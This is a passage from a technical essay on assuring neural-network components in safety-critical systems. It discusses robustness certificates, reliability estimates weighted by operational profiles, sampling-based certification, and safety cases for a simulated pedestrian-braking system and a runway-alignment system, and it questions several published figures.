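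*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes a much more ambitious proposal with the same dependence. It proposes that advanced AI systems come with three things: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. For the taxiing aircraft, the world model is the generator and the equations of motion, and the specification is to stay on the runway. Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs about the physical world can at best concern rough approximations of it over short periods. The taxiing work lends some support to this objection, because it left the match between model and world unproven even for 128 grey pixels from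 one stretch of runway. The proof still has some value, since engineers can test a stated assumption about the generator, but the guarantee can be no more credible than the world model.

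## From robustness to a probability of failure

A proof about the taxiing aircraft either succeeds or fails, but a system safety analysis usually needs a probability of failure. An engineer adding up the ways an underwater robot could hit a pipeline wants to know how often the robot's classifier will be wrong, as well as how often a thruster will fail. Researchers mainly at the University of Liverpool have tried to derive the classifier's probability of failure from robustness results, first with an outline argument and then with a model they tested on several networks.

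### The claims in order

Zhao and colleagues drew their 2020 framework in Goal Structuring Notation. From the top down, it makes these claims:

1. The network is sufficiently safe.
2. It has all the properties that matter for safety. The framework develops only reliability in full and treats others, such as interpretability and fairness, briefly.
3. Its probability of failure per demand is below a required limit, at a stated confidence. For a classifier, a demand is typically one camera image.
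4. Evidence from development, including robustness proofs, already gives some confidence in a bound on that probability.
5. Operation without failures raises this confidence far enough to support claim 3.

The fifth claim depends on the assumptions that the failure probability is constant, that demands are independent and that the operational profile does not change. The assessor has to examine these statistical assumptions separately.

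For the fourth claim, Zhao and colleagues give an example in which every input is a point on a line. A verifier proves robustness in a short stretch around each of several points, and ε is the share of the line that these stretches leave uncovered. If all points on the line are equally likely and the network is right throughout each stretch, it fails with a probability of at most ε. But the verifier could have a bug, or the correct class could change within a stretch. The assessor therefore states a confidence θ:

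> Pr(failure probability ≤ ε) = θ

Zhao and colleagues consider justifying a value for θ an open challenge. They suggest using expert judgment and records of how often verification tools have been wrong.

### Operation without failures

If a system fails with probability p on each demand, it gets through n independent demands without failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After n demands and no failures, the upper limit on p at 95 percent confidence is the value that makes this probability 5 percent:

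> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Supporting a claimed failure probability of 10⁻⁶ per demand takes about 3 million demands without a failure, or about 4.7 million with one failure. The demands must come from the operational profile, and somebody has to know the right answer to each.

Prior confidence can shorten the test. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a belief about p and updates it with data. The assessor normally has to give a probability for every possible value of p, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a convenient choice, such as treating all values as equally likely, can make the result dangerously optimistic. They instead use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the belief that the evidence supports and assumes the worst about everything else.

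Suppose an assessor is 90 percent confident that p is at most 10⁻⁵ and needs to show that it is at most 10⁻⁴. In the worst case that fits this belief, p is exactly 10⁻⁵ with probability 0.9 and just above 10⁻⁴ with probability 0.1. After n demands without failure, the assessor's confidence is at least:

> 0.9(1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ / [0.9(1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ]

This reaches 95 percent after about 8,300 demands, compared with about 30,000 for the formula without a prior. If a set of robustness proofs could justify the assessor's prior, it would remove the need for more than 20,000 demands here.

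### Why volume is the wrong measure

Measuring the uncovered share works for a line but not for images. If the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image run from 0 to 1, every possible image is a point in a cube with 3,072 dimensions. A certificate at radius 2/255 covers a box with sides of 4/255. Its share of the cube is:

> (4/255)³⁰⁷² ≈ 10⁻⁵⁵⁴³

Certificates for all 10,000 test images would cover at most about 10⁻⁵⁵³⁹ of the cube. The uncovered share ε is then practically 1, and the bound on the failure probability is no better than for a network without certificates. As with the MNIST boxes, nearly all of this space is meaningless noise, so a useful measure has to weight each region by the operational profile.

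Weighting makes coverage meaningful, but the covered share can still be tiny. A new photograph falls in a certified box only if each of its 3,072 values is within two steps of the corresponding value in a single test image, and photographs of different scenes almost never come that close. The engineer therefore has to treat the test images as a sample and use the verifier's success rate on them to estimate its success rate on new images.

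For example, the verifier certified 66.04 percent of 10,000 test images for the first of Kaulen's networks. If those images were a random sample from the operational profile, the engineer could claim at 95 percent confidence that at most 34.7 percent of future images can be misclassified after a change of up to 2/255. The bound is weak, but unlike the volume calculation, it describes the network in use.

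### A weighted sum over cells

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, proposed a model that builds the profile into the calculation. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extended it to images and robots. The model divides the input space into m small cells and calculates the probability λ that the network misclassifies a random input:

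> λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the network misclassifies an input from that cell. The calculation has four steps:

1. **Choose the cells.** Find the smallest distance between recorded inputs with different labels, and make the cells small enough that each should have only one correct label.
2. **Estimate how often each cell occurs.** A technique called kernel density estimation does this by spreading every recorded input over its neighbourhood and adding up the results.
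3. **Estimate the misclassification rate in each cell.** Draw random inputs from the cell and count the wrong answers. Recorded inputs in the cell supply the correct label. If there are none, the network's own majority answer counts as correct. If the recorded labels conflict, the rate is set to 1.
4. **Add up the products.** The uncertainty of the individual estimates gives an upper bound on λ at a chosen confidence.

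Suppose an invented classifier has only three cells:

| Cell | Probability in use | Evidence | Misclassification rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | Certificate for the whole cell | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.25 | Sampling | 0.0001 | 0.000025 |
| C | 0.05 | Sampling | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| Total | 1.00 | | | 0.000525 |

Cell C is the rarest but contributes 95 percent of the total. A certificate for all of cell B would lower the total by less than 5 percent. Halving the misclassification rate in cell C would lower it by almost half. A developer who certifies the easiest regions first could therefore cover 95 percent of the inputs in use and barely change the result.

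A safety engineer can put this number into a fault tree, a diagram that shows how component failures combine into a system failure. Dong and colleagues count only the first image of each object as an input, because successive images of the same object are not independent. If a robot meets 20 objects on a mission, the invented classifier makes about 0.0105 errors per mission. Suppose each error brings the robot too close to a pipeline unless acoustic guidance prevents it, and that the guidance fails once in 100 times. The robot then comes too close on about one mission in 10,000, provided that the classifier and the acoustic guidance fail independently.

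### When a certificate justifies a zero

A failure rate of zero for cell A requires more than local robustness. The whole cell must have one correct label, the network must give that label, and the certificate must cover the entire cell. If the network gives the same wrong label throughout cell A, the certificate is still valid, but the true failure rate there is 1 and the total rises to about 0.70.

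If there is one chance in 1,000 that the label is wrong throughout cell A, the expected failure probability rises by 0.0007, which is more than the original total. Sampling can't justify a failure rate of zero. If 10,000 random inputs from cell A produced no errors, the rate could still be as high as 0.0003 at 95 percent confidence, which would add 0.00021 to the total.

Dong and colleagues note that the region a verifier can prove is usually smaller than a cell. If the proof covers 80 percent of a cell's volume and inputs are spread evenly, a safe value for the rate is 0.2, the proportion left uncovered. They write that the rate can be set to the proportion covered, but presumably mean the proportion uncovered, because the proportion covered would give a fully proven cell a rate of 1. If the inputs are not spread evenly, they could all fall in the unproven fifth, and the only safe value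 is 1.

This fallback is almost useless for images. If a proof reaches 90 percent of the way from the centre of a CIFAR-10 cell to each side, it covers only 0.9³⁰⁷² of the cell's volume, or about 10⁻¹⁴¹. The engineer must either prove the whole cell robust or estimate its failure rate by sampling.

### What the case studies found

Dong and colleagues first tested the model on points in a square, using one dataset from a challenge run by the rail company Siemens Mobility and two artificial datasets. With only two inputs, they could evaluate every cell, of which there were 62,500 for each of the first two datasets and 250,000 for the third.

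| Dataset | Error on test points | Unweighted average over cells | Estimate weighted by profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the Siemens challenge, weighting raises the estimate because many inputs fall near the class boundary, where errors are common. But if the test points represent the operational profile, the test error and the last column estimate the same quantity and should be close. For the sparse data, they differ by a factor of almost ten.

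Dong and colleagues attribute the low cell averages to the networks' robustness, but the rule for empty cells may be a better explanation. If a network is wrong throughout an empty cell, the wrong label wins the vote and the network gets a rate of zero there. Sparse data leave more cells empty, and the difference between the columns is indeed smallest for the dense data.

The published upper bounds also look too tight. For the Siemens challenge, the bound at 97.5 percent confidence is 0.4899 percent, barely above the estimate of 0.4891 percent. With the variance in the same table, 0.000004, the formula gives a bound of about 0.88 percent. The published bound fits only if 0.000004 is a standard deviation.

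An image has too many cells to evaluate, so Dong and colleagues sampled boxes around recorded images and took a weighted average. They compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, using a radius of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10.

| Network | Error on test images | Estimated misclassification probability |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 2.12% | 0.018% |
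| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 16.28% | 9.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network is better on clean test images, but the adversarially trained one is better by the model's estimate. The estimate assumes inputs are spread evenly within each box, so it applies to images in which every colour value is randomly off by up to about 25 steps out of 255. An engineer whose camera produces much less noise should probably choose the ordinary network.

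They also tried a formal verifier, AI2, on one box for each of the four networks, and it could not prove any of them robust. Sampling gave misclassification rates below 10⁻¹⁸ for three of the boxes and 42 percent for the fourth. Rates that small can't be observed directly, so the sampling method approaches an error in stages. At each stage it keeps roughly the tenth of the samples closest to an error and draws new ones from there, so a rate of 10⁻²² takes about 22 stages. The method could miss a small region of errors far from the path of these samples.

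The robot studies used networks that detect objects. For a simulated underwater vehicle inspecting six kinds of object, adversarial training improved the estimated reliability. For a real ground vehicle that recognises traffic signs, it lowered average precision on test images from 0.99 to 0.80 overall, and from 0.99 to 0.52 for one-way signs. Dong and colleagues concluded that a classifier can become less reliable overall if it loses too much accuracy. They also applied the model to CORONET, a decision tree with 11 inputs that helps doctors assess cancer patients with COVID-19. The model's estimate agreed with one from 100,000 random samples.

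### Where the weights come from

The weighted sum is only as accurate as the operational profile, which is hard to estimate for images because recorded images are sparse in a space with thousands of dimensions. Developers also often collect equal numbers of each class so that the network learns them all, whereas a robot in use may see a thousand pipes for every gas canister.

Dong and colleagues address the first problem by compressing the images. They train an autoencoder, a network that reduces an image to a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. They then estimate the profile from those numbers, using 8 for MNIST and for the underwater images, and 16 for CIFAR-10. The reconstructed underwater images keep the essential features of the objects but blur the background. If silt in the background causes errors, a profile estimated this way may not distinguish silty water from clear water.

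They have several replies to the problem of unrepresentative data:

- Engineers can reweight the data or add generated images, using expert knowledge and records from similar products.
- The profile needs no labels, so operators can collect the data cheaply.
- A system can keep updating the profile in use and watch for sudden changes.
- Some fields, such as self-driving cars, already have records of millions of miles.

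The replies are reasonable for common conditions, but rare conditions can account for most of the total failure probability. If a condition never appears in 1,000 recorded images, its probability could still be as high as 0.3 percent. If the network always fails in that condition, the condition could add as much as 0.003 to the failure probability, almost six times the total for the invented classifier. Updating the profile during use would reveal the condition only after the system has met it.

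Even a rough profile can help developers decide what to test. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue that searches that ignore the profile are likely to waste effort on adversarial examples that are unrealistic or very rare in use. They propose searching for examples the system is relatively likely to encounter.

### Certification by sampling alone

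In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose certifying AI systems without formal proof. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances the system must withstand. The developer then estimates the failure probability by sampling, which requires no access to the network's weights.

The method uses an existing tool called RoMA, which adds many random disturbances to a correctly classified image and records the highest score any wrong class receives each time. If these scores follow a normal distribution, possibly after a mathematical transformation, RoMA calculates how often a score would cross a threshold and cause an error. A second tool, gRoMA, averages the results over a sample of images and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error of that average. Unlike randomized smoothing, the method doesn't guarantee that every disturbance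 up to a given size is harmless.

The normal distribution lets RoMA estimate failure rates far too small to measure by counting failures in its sample. Suppose the wrong-class scores average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05. A threshold of 0.40 is six standard deviations above the mean, so the estimated failure rate is about 10⁻⁹. Now suppose that one disturbance in 100,000 falls in a narrow region where the wrong class scores 0.9. A sample of 1,000 disturbances has a 99 percent chance of missing that region, and the estimate would then be 10,000 times too low. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss such a region, which can lead RoMA to certify an unsafe system.

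RoMA reportedly came within 1 percent of exact counts on the ACAS Xu networks, in under 16 minutes rather than hours. This is good evidence for ordinary failure rates. But if the 1 percent means one percentage point, an error that size would be ten million times a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹.

Levy and Perl illustrate the proposal with an emergency braking system and that same target, but report no measured failure rates. They note that Hoeffding's inequality gives the required sample size in advance without working it out. For a margin t and a risk α that the bound is wrong, it is:

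> n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

With t = 10⁻⁹ and α = 0.01, this comes to 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. A computer processing a billion images per second would take 73 years. The formula for trials without failure requires only about 4.6 billion images at the same confidence. Levy and Perl concede that Hoeffding's bound is conservative and may prevent developers from certifying systems that are safe enough.

The units also differ, because the target is 10⁻⁹ per operating hour and RoMA estimates a probability per disturbed image. A camera taking 30 images per second produces 108,000 an hour, so a rate of 10⁻⁹ per image could mean about one error in 10,000 hours.

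The proposal divides the total risk among conditions such as glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, each weighted by how often it occurs. Like the cell model, this weighted sum omits any condition that nobody has listed. Levy and Perl make clear that the certificate also doesn't cover deliberate attacks, unfamiliar inputs or later changes in the environment. Because gRoMA tests only images that the network classifies correctly, the bound leaves out ordinary errors. A network that misses 5 percent of pedestrians in undisturbed images could pass, so the developer would have to measure those errors separately and add them.

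### Claims that need a proof, a sample or both

The right kind of evidence depends on whether a claim concerns every input in a region or how often something happens in use.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| No change of up to 2/255 alters the class of this image | Certificate |
| A network never advises "clear of conflict" in a given region | Certificate |
| The classifier is wrong on fewer than one in 10,000 images in use | Labelled sample from the operational profile |
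| Random sensor noise rarely changes the class | Sample with realistic noise |
| For at least 65 percent of images in use, no change of up to 2/255 causes an error | Certificates for a labelled sample from the profile |
| The weighted sum over cells is below a limit, with some rates set to zero | Certificates for those cells, and samples for the other rates and the profile |

A random sample can't support the first two claims because a single exception would make them false, and the sample may not contain it. If exceptions are rare and nobody is looking for them, a low failure rate may be enough. But an attacker can search for exceptions and use them repeatedly. The operational profile then depends on the attacker's choices, so an engineer can't estimate it from past images.

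## Complete safety arguments for pedestrian braking and runway alignment

A classifier's failure probability is not enough to show that the system around it is safe. Two published safety arguments start with a claim about the whole system and work down to the requirements on a neural network. One is for a simulated car that brakes for pedestrians, and the other is for a proposed aircraft system that steers along the runway after landing. Neither relies on a robustness certificate, largely because of how the engineers wrote the requirements.

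### From a hazard to requirements on the network

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for arguing that a machine learning component is acceptably safe within its system. The method combines a development process with ready-made argument patterns. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies it to SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. The paper describes six stages in AMLAS: scoping the argument, setting the network's safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Developers can verify the model by testing or by formal verification, so certificates can serve as evidence in an AMLAS argument.

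SMIRK's radar reports any object that the car would hit within four seconds. A network called YOLOv5 then looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, a second network, the anomaly detector, compares the image with the training data, and the car does not brake if the image differs too much from that data. The operational design domain is a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

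The argument gets from a hazard to the network in four steps:

1. **Hazard:** The car fails to brake for a pedestrian.
2. **System requirement:** The car brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.
3. **Component requirement:** The component identifies pedestrians in all valid scenarios once the radar predicts a collision within four seconds.
4. **Detailed requirements:** Performance requirements set numerical limits, such as missing at most 7 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres. Robustness requirements cover variation in the input.

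The anomaly detector is meant to address a second hazard, braking for something that is not a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues consider this hazard very hard for the driver to control, whereas a driver can still brake for a pedestrian that SMIRK has missed.

The broadest of the four robustness requirements is that the component "shall perform as required in all situations" the car may encounter within its domain. The other three require it to identify pedestrians regardless of their upright pose, size and appearance. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that AMLAS always bases safety requirements on the model's performance and robustness, but robustness in these requirements means much more than stability under small pixel changes.

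### Evidence from three simulated pedestrians

Engineers who had not developed the network tested it on 208,884 new images. These show three simulated people, a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker, as well as some cubes and pyramids. To check the robustness requirements, the engineers compared results for different groups of images. The published counts give these miss rates:

| Images of pedestrians | Misses, YOLOv5 alone | Misses, with anomaly detector |
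|---|---|---|
| Running | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Walking | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| Businesswoman | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Construction worker | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| Child | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Touching the edge of the image | 16.0% | 21.9% |

Most of the missed children were more than 80 metres away, beyond the range in the requirements. Within 50 metres, SMIRK missed pedestrians in 3.2 percent of images, below the limit of 7 percent. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all the requirements.

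The results for the construction worker are a reason to doubt this for appearance. The anomaly detector adds 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them are images of him. The training data contained only people in casual and business clothes, so the detector presumably rejects his work clothes as unfamiliar. With the detector switched on, SMIRK misses him about 30 times as often as the businesswoman. Once SMIRK rejects an object as an anomaly, it also keeps rejecting that object, so a single rejected image could prevent braking. Borg and colleagues list the problems with children and partly hidden pedestrians in their log of erroneous behaviour, but not the problem with the construction worker.

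They also ran 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, four of them with the construction worker. SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in all 25 but still hit the pedestrian in two. In one of these, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. SMIRK had already braked as early as it could, so a more robust network would not have prevented the collision.

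### Why a certificate would not have met the requirements

No pixel-distance certificate would have satisfied any of SMIRK's four robustness requirements. A different pose, size or choice of clothing changes many pixels by far more than 2/255. The broadest requirement covers every situation in the domain, not just the small region around one image that a certificate covers. A certificate for YOLOv5 would also not have revealed the problem with the construction worker, because the anomaly detector causes it.

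A certificate could support a narrower requirement about camera noise, but SMIRK has no such requirement. The certificate would also have to cover the box that YOLOv5 draws around the pedestrian, as well as the class label. The tests count a detection as correct if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes is at least half of the total area they cover. The verifier would need to prove that no permitted noise pushes this ratio below one half or the network's confidence below its threshold.

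Borg and colleagues chose testing because they considered formal methods less mature for a model as complex as YOLOv5, which has about 7.5 million parameters. SMIRK's camera images also have about 350 times as many pixels as CIFAR-10 images. Testing was a reasonable choice, but even with a verifier that could handle the network, they would have needed a different requirement to prove.

### Intent, correctness and innocuity

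The runway argument concerns a much smaller network. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centreline after touchdown. Three cameras each feed a network that estimates the aircraft's lateral position and heading. A flight management system combines the estimates and sends commands to the autopilot. Paul and colleagues assign the system level A, the most critical, because a failure could be catastrophic. The FAA published their research but has not adopted it as policy.

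They argue for safety through three Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative route to approval for software that existing standards do not suit:

- **Intent:** The written requirements correctly and completely describe what people want the product to do.
- **Correctness:** The product meets those requirements under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** Anything in the product that the requirements do not call for has no unacceptable impact.

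Each property has its own argument, in which a set of premises supports one claim. A robustness certificate would belong in the correctness argument. Paul and colleagues explain that engineers can use the premises in these arguments to connect local properties of the network, such as robustness and accuracy, through the requirements to the system's safety assessment.

Innocuity is harder to show for a network than for ordinary software because the network's weights do not correspond to individual requirements. Paul and colleagues therefore require the developer to identify every failure condition of the component and mitigate each one with a requirement on either the component or the equipment that receives its output. They concede that the list of failure conditions is hard to prove complete.

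As one mitigation, the flight management system must announce a failure if all three sets of estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This would catch unrelated errors. But if darkness causes the same error in all three networks, their estimates may agree and still be wrong. Ten cycles may also be too long. The training images are one second apart, and at that rate an aircraft rolling at 30 metres per second would travel 300 metres before the announcement.

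### A robustness requirement on the training data

Paul and colleagues use the same kind of simulated runway images as the taxiing study. The network's creators had shrunk the images to 8 by 16 grey pixels so that they could analyse the network with Marabou, a formal verifier. The network has only 32 hidden units, about a tenth as many as an ACAS Xu network, so it should be easy to verify. However, Paul and colleagues report no formal robustness result.

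Their evidence about the network comes from tests. The network was trained on 179,327 images taken in the morning, in the afternoon, at night and under overcast skies. Its average squared error on new images is between 2.7 and 3.7 in the three daytime conditions and 15.7 at night. This figure combines position and heading errors, so an engineer cannot use it to tell how far the estimated position might be from the true one.

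Robustness is part of the hazard assessment, where one failure condition is that common noise or distortion, such as a slight tilt, makes the network return wrong values. The requirement meant to mitigate this is that the training data include deliberately altered copies of images (augmentation) that cover all known non-adversarial variations that can affect the output.

A developer could meet this requirement and still have a fragile network, because training on noisy images doesn't guarantee a robust one. A network with excellent certificates would fail the requirement if its developer had not augmented the training data. Paul and colleagues call the requirement notional and do not assess its quality.

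The requirements on the network's output cover the aircraft's angle to the centreline but set no error limit. A verifier needs a numerical limit to check, so engineers would have to add one before any certificate could support the correctness argument. The requirements also omit lateral position, which is a problem for the intent argument because the autopilot needs both values.

### Where NASA places formal verification

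*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), written by researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center, lists evidence to inform the FAA's guidance. It includes formal methods under verification and validation, alongside traceability and evidence of how well the data cover the requirements. Developers would use formal methods to specify, analyse and check properties. The list also covers requirements, data, model performance, implementation and integration, so formal verification is one of many kinds of evidence.

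Agogino and colleagues define evidence as a product of development together with a verifiable statement of fact. A certificate fits this definition well if the statement gives the certificate's region and limit. For robustness, they want developers to define how much the input and output may each vary, and where in the input space the property must hold.

They also name two things that evidence about a model cannot easily show. The first is good performance on new inputs. They think developers can determine this only empirically, because nobody can completely sample an input space that may be infinite. This claim seems too strong for the avionics functions that Clavière studied, where engineers can compute the right answer, but it fits cameras, where they cannot.

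The other is safety, because performance metrics do not readily relate to safety objectives. In SMIRK, for example, with the anomaly detector on, 512 of the 533 false detections come from images of the child, nearly all at more than 80 metres, where the predicted box often overlaps the true one too little. These detections count as errors, even though braking for a child on a collision course is the right action. Agogino and colleagues leave open how much evidence is enough for a given level of criticality.

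### A fragment in which the certificate supports a requirement

This invented fragment uses the small runway network. Suppose an analysis of the steering shows that the estimated position must be within 1.5 metres of the true position. The engineers allow 1.0 metre for errors on a recorded image and 0.5 metres for the effect of sensor noise. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, they can then write a requirement that a certificate can support: "Sensor noise of up to 0.01 per pixel shall not change the estimated position by more than 0.5 metres."

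The engineers collect 3,000 images, each from a different landing, and measure the aircraft's true position for each. Around each image xᵢ, a verifier proves:

> for all x′ with ‖x′ − xᵢ‖ ≤ 0.01 in the L∞ norm, |f(x′) − f(xᵢ)| ≤ 0.5

Here f is the estimated position in metres. The argument has these nodes:

- Goal G1: The estimated position is within 1.5 metres of the true one for at least 99.9 percent of images, whatever the permitted noise.
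- Context C1, attached to G1: One named runway, in dry daylight, with one type of camera.
- Strategy S1, supporting G1: Add the error on a recorded image to the largest change that noise can cause.
- Goal G2, supporting S1: The estimate is within 1.0 metre for all 3,000 images. The evidence is the measured positions.
- Goal G3, supporting S1: Noise changes the estimate by at most 0.5 metres around all 3,000 images. The evidence is the certificates.
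- Goal G4, supporting S1: The 3,000 images are a random sample of those the system will meet in C1. The evidence is the record of how the engineers chose them.

If every image passes both checks, the formula for operation without failures gives G1 at 95 percent confidence, because 3/3,000 is 0.1 percent. The certificate helps here because the engineers could not have tried every pattern of noise.

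### Reasons that could defeat it

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. Several could defeat this fragment:

| Defeater | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Image processing enlarges the noise before it reaches the network | A proof that includes the processing, or a larger radius |
| The recorded images already contain noise | A radius that covers the difference between two noisy images |
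| The camera's noise exceeds the limit | Measurements from installed cameras at different temperatures and light levels |
| The recorded landings do not represent later ones | New images from later landings, with a narrower C1 if they differ |
| The measured positions are wrong | An independent survey of a sample of positions |
| The verifier has a bug or ignores rounding | A second verifier, and a margin for rounding errors |
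| The aircraft runs a converted version of the network | The same proof for the converted version |
| An error of 1.5 metres is too large for the steering | A closed-loop analysis, as for taxiing |

The first two defeaters succeed against the certificates as they stand. Before an image reaches the network, the software averages the brightest pixels in each block and then shifts all 128 values so that their mean is 0.5. Averaging can't enlarge the noise limit, but the shift can. If noise raises one value by 0.01 and lowers the other 127 by the same amount, the mean falls by almost 0.01. The software then adds almost 0.01 to every value, so the raised value ends up nearly 0.02 too high.

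A recorded image may also be off by 0.01 in one direction and the next image of the same scene by 0.01 in the opposite direction. The two images can then differ by 0.02 at the camera and by nearly 0.04 at the network. The engineers therefore need certificates at 0.04, where the limit of 0.5 metres may not hold.

The third defeater is hard to rule out because real noise often has no strict maximum. If the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.0025, the limit of 0.01 is four standard deviations away. The software first resizes each image to 128 by 256 pixels, and about two of these 32,768 pixels would exceed the limit in a typical image. The engineers could instead set the limit on the noise after the averaging, where it is probably smaller. They would still have to measure how often an image exceeds the limit and add that share to the 0.1 percent.

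### Persuasive arguments with false premises

A critic of assurance arguments could point out that the fragment looked convincing until someone examined the image processing. The people who develop a system usually also write the argument for it, so they tend to look for evidence that supports it. A formal proof can make this worse, because reviewers who see that a verifier has proven G3 may check the proof and overlook the assumption about noise, where the argument fails.

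SMIRK's safety case has a similar problem, although it includes no formal proof. One performance requirement is that in 99 percent of sequences of five consecutive images, SMIRK must miss a pedestrian in no more than one image. This allows failures in 1 percent of sequences, but the test report allows them in 3 percent. With the anomaly detector on, SMIRK fails in 2.3 percent, so it passes the test but does not meet the requirement as written. One of the two limits may be a misprint, but readers of an argument that cites "all requirements met" will not see the discrepancy unless they compare the limits themselves.

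Writing an argument also takes a lot of work. AMLAS calls for 34 separate items of evidence, and Borg and colleagues report that their safety case was large even though its domain was very restricted. A reviewer with limited time may read the diagram and check only some of the evidence.

Defenders can reply that readers can find these faults because the argument's premises are explicit. Borg and colleagues published their requirements and counts, so a reader can compare the limits and notice the construction worker. A robustness score alone would not have revealed either problem. Explicit defeaters go further by making doubts part of the argument. If SMIRK's developers had recorded "The anomaly detector may reject pedestrians in unfamiliar clothes", they would have had to answer it with the results for the construction worker. Paul and colleagues report that other researchers have used defeaters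 to assess doubts about Overarching Properties arguments for three machine learning systems.

Defeaters only partly solve the problem, because somebody has to think of them, and a long list of easy ones can make a weak argument look thorough. They work best when the reviewer is independent of the developers, knows the system well enough to find the difficult ones, and has the authority to leave them unresolved. For the runway fragment, such a reviewer could reject 3,000 valid certificates because their radius is too small.
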